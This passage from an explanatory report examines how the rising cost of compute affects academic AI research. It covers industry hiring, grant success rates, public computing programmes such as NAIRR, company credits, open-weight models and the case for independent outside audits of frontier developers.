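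The evidence is less clear for research as a whole. Besiroglu and colleagues compared 25 subfields of machine learning, using about 1.2 million publications. A 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, that share fell by 2.8%. Expensive research may be driving academics out, or companies may be moving into commercially promising subfields and using their greater computing power there.

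Other obstacles would remain even if compute were free:

- **Pay.** Some AI scientists in industry earn millions of dollars a year. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.
- **Engineers.** Large clusters need specialists to keep thousands of chips working together, and university research groups rarely employ them.
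- **Private data.** Companies collect data from their users that outsiders can't buy.
- **Secrecy.** The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 didn't release the training code.
- **Choice.** A small improvement to a well-understood method may be valuable to a company but of little scientific interest.

These causes are hard to separate because a company with money can hire the people, collect the data and buy the chips, and some scientists leave universities partly for access to chips. But the recent PhD figures are evidence against compute costs being the main reason people choose industry. Frontier training kept getting more expensive after 2022, yet all the growth in new AI PhDs went to academia. A weaker job market at technology companies might explain this, and the figures don't rule it out.

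Cost also affects who can compete for research money. Allen and Taufer report that spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while it stayed almost flat at the 25th percentile. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computing research, the success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. This raised the average number of proposals a researcher needs to win a grant from about four to more than five. Researchers at universities with staff to help write proposals can manage the extra work more easily than lecturers with heavy teaching loads.

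### What small budgets can and can't do

Researchers have done some of the most useful work on large models with very little compute and without training one. The correction of Chinchilla's scaling formula, for example, required no new training runs. FlashAttention, a faster way to do a transformer's central calculation, came largely from Stanford researchers in 2022, and Khandelwal and colleagues used it to speed up their own transformer runs.

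Small groups can also test other people's explanations. When OpenAI's image model CLIP did very well in 2021, researchers first credited its training objective, the goal it was trained to meet. More controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field loses such corrections when smaller groups avoid experiments that involve pretraining. Dwyer points out that researchers have rarely tested whether scaling laws derived on large clusters hold on modest hardware, which small groups could do.

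Other questions require scale. The reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues would have taken a group with four GPUs more than 11 years. A university can also invent a method whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, as the transformer's does, but it may lack the compute to discover this.

Many researchers study models that someone else has trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about it at one leading conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined. Most of the teams using these models couldn't have trained an equivalent themselves, but they could still study a model's behaviour, adapt it or examine its internal workings.

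Research that tests existing systems depends more on access than on training budgets. Ahmed and Wahed cite a study in which researchers tested speech recognition systems from several large companies and found higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers. The researchers needed recordings and permission to use the systems, but they didn't have to build their own.

### Public computing, company credits and open models

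The most prominent American remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. GovExec (2026) reports that NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. It reached many people, but these figures don't show whether they did research they couldn't have done without it.

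In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the permanent version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for coordination and support, and the original call for proposals excluded buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre can therefore help researchers find and use computers, but it depends on others to supply them. When NSF issued the call in 2025, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale programme, FedScoop noted.

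Formal access to older public programmes has not led to equal use. Researchers at R1 universities, the official category for the most research-intensive American institutions, made up 71% of users of NSF's national computing systems between 2014 and 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. Where researchers work probably explains part of this, but Allen and Taufer also ask whether researchers elsewhere know how to use the systems.

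The 2023 *Science* paper found that Canadian academics' demand for GPUs on their national platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform had recently met only 20% of that demand.

Khandelwal and colleagues report that a larger public investment in Switzerland was to give its universities 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to share. That is 2,500 times as many chips as a typical academic can use, and H100s are faster than the chips most academics have. At the utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume, the whole system could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about 70 to 165 days, but no other project could use it during that time.

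| Resource | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Typical academic in the 2024 survey | 4 GPUs |
| Swiss universities together | 10,000 H100s |
| Estimated cluster for GPT-4.5 alone | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s |
| World AI computing capacity | equivalent to 17.1 million H100s |

Public programmes could in principle give academics enough compute to repeat what companies did a few years earlier. Keeping up with the frontier would cost far more. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026, although much of its spending went on serving customers.

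Company credits help researchers who need a lot of computing power for a short time, but they are an expensive way to meet a steady need. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. At that price, $200,000 of credit would last about 18 months. The real difference is smaller because owners also have to pay for electricity and staff. Credits give companies some influence over which projects go ahead, which could be awkward if a project examines the company's own products.

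Open-weight models have probably done the most to widen access, since anyone can study a model that cost millions of dollars to train and is only months behind the best closed ones. But the largest are hard to run on academic hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, while four A100s together have 320 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use smaller versions or pay for access by the token, but the second option usually doesn't let them examine the model's internal computations.

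Researchers also can't learn from the weights alone how a model came to behave as it does. To test whether a certain kind of training data caused a problem, they need the training data and code, and enough compute to retrain the model without the suspect data. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is closer to an affordable size, with 32 billion parameters. Stanford HAI reports that its results on several benchmarks are comparable to those of Grok 4, a model almost 90 times its size. Even so, four A100s would take more than three years to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter at the speed Khandelwal and colleagues measured.

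### Independent scrutiny and the division of labour

There is a reasonable case for leaving frontier models to companies. Training runs are expensive, and society gains little if 50 universities each pay for a similar one. Companies can raise the money and employ the engineers, while academics explore a wider range of ideas and train the next generation of researchers. Ahmed and Wahed cite research finding that scientists who collaborated with industry later produced more papers, weighted by citations, apparently because each side specialised in what it did best. Universities have also benefited from tools that companies gave away, including BERT and the programming framework PyTorch.

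This arrangement works only as long as companies share enough of what they learn. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes an older division of labour between universities and companies that a few companies have begun to erase. It also warns of the usual harms of monopoly, including less competition in research. Basic and applied research also overlap heavily in AI. For example, the transformer came from Google and was soon in commercial use. If companies now keep such discoveries private, academics can't build on them and may spend years rediscovering what a company already knows.

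The efficiency argument is weakest for safety and fairness testing, because a company can't provide an independent check on itself. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that public computing programmes should prioritise work that companies have less reason to fund, such as making models easier to understand and testing their security. They also recommend independent audits and letting outside researchers examine private models under agreed conditions.

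An outside examiner can assess a frontier developer without matching its computing budget. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on internal data and staff interviews, which public computing could not have supplied. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. A legal right of access might have changed that, unlike more chips for universities.
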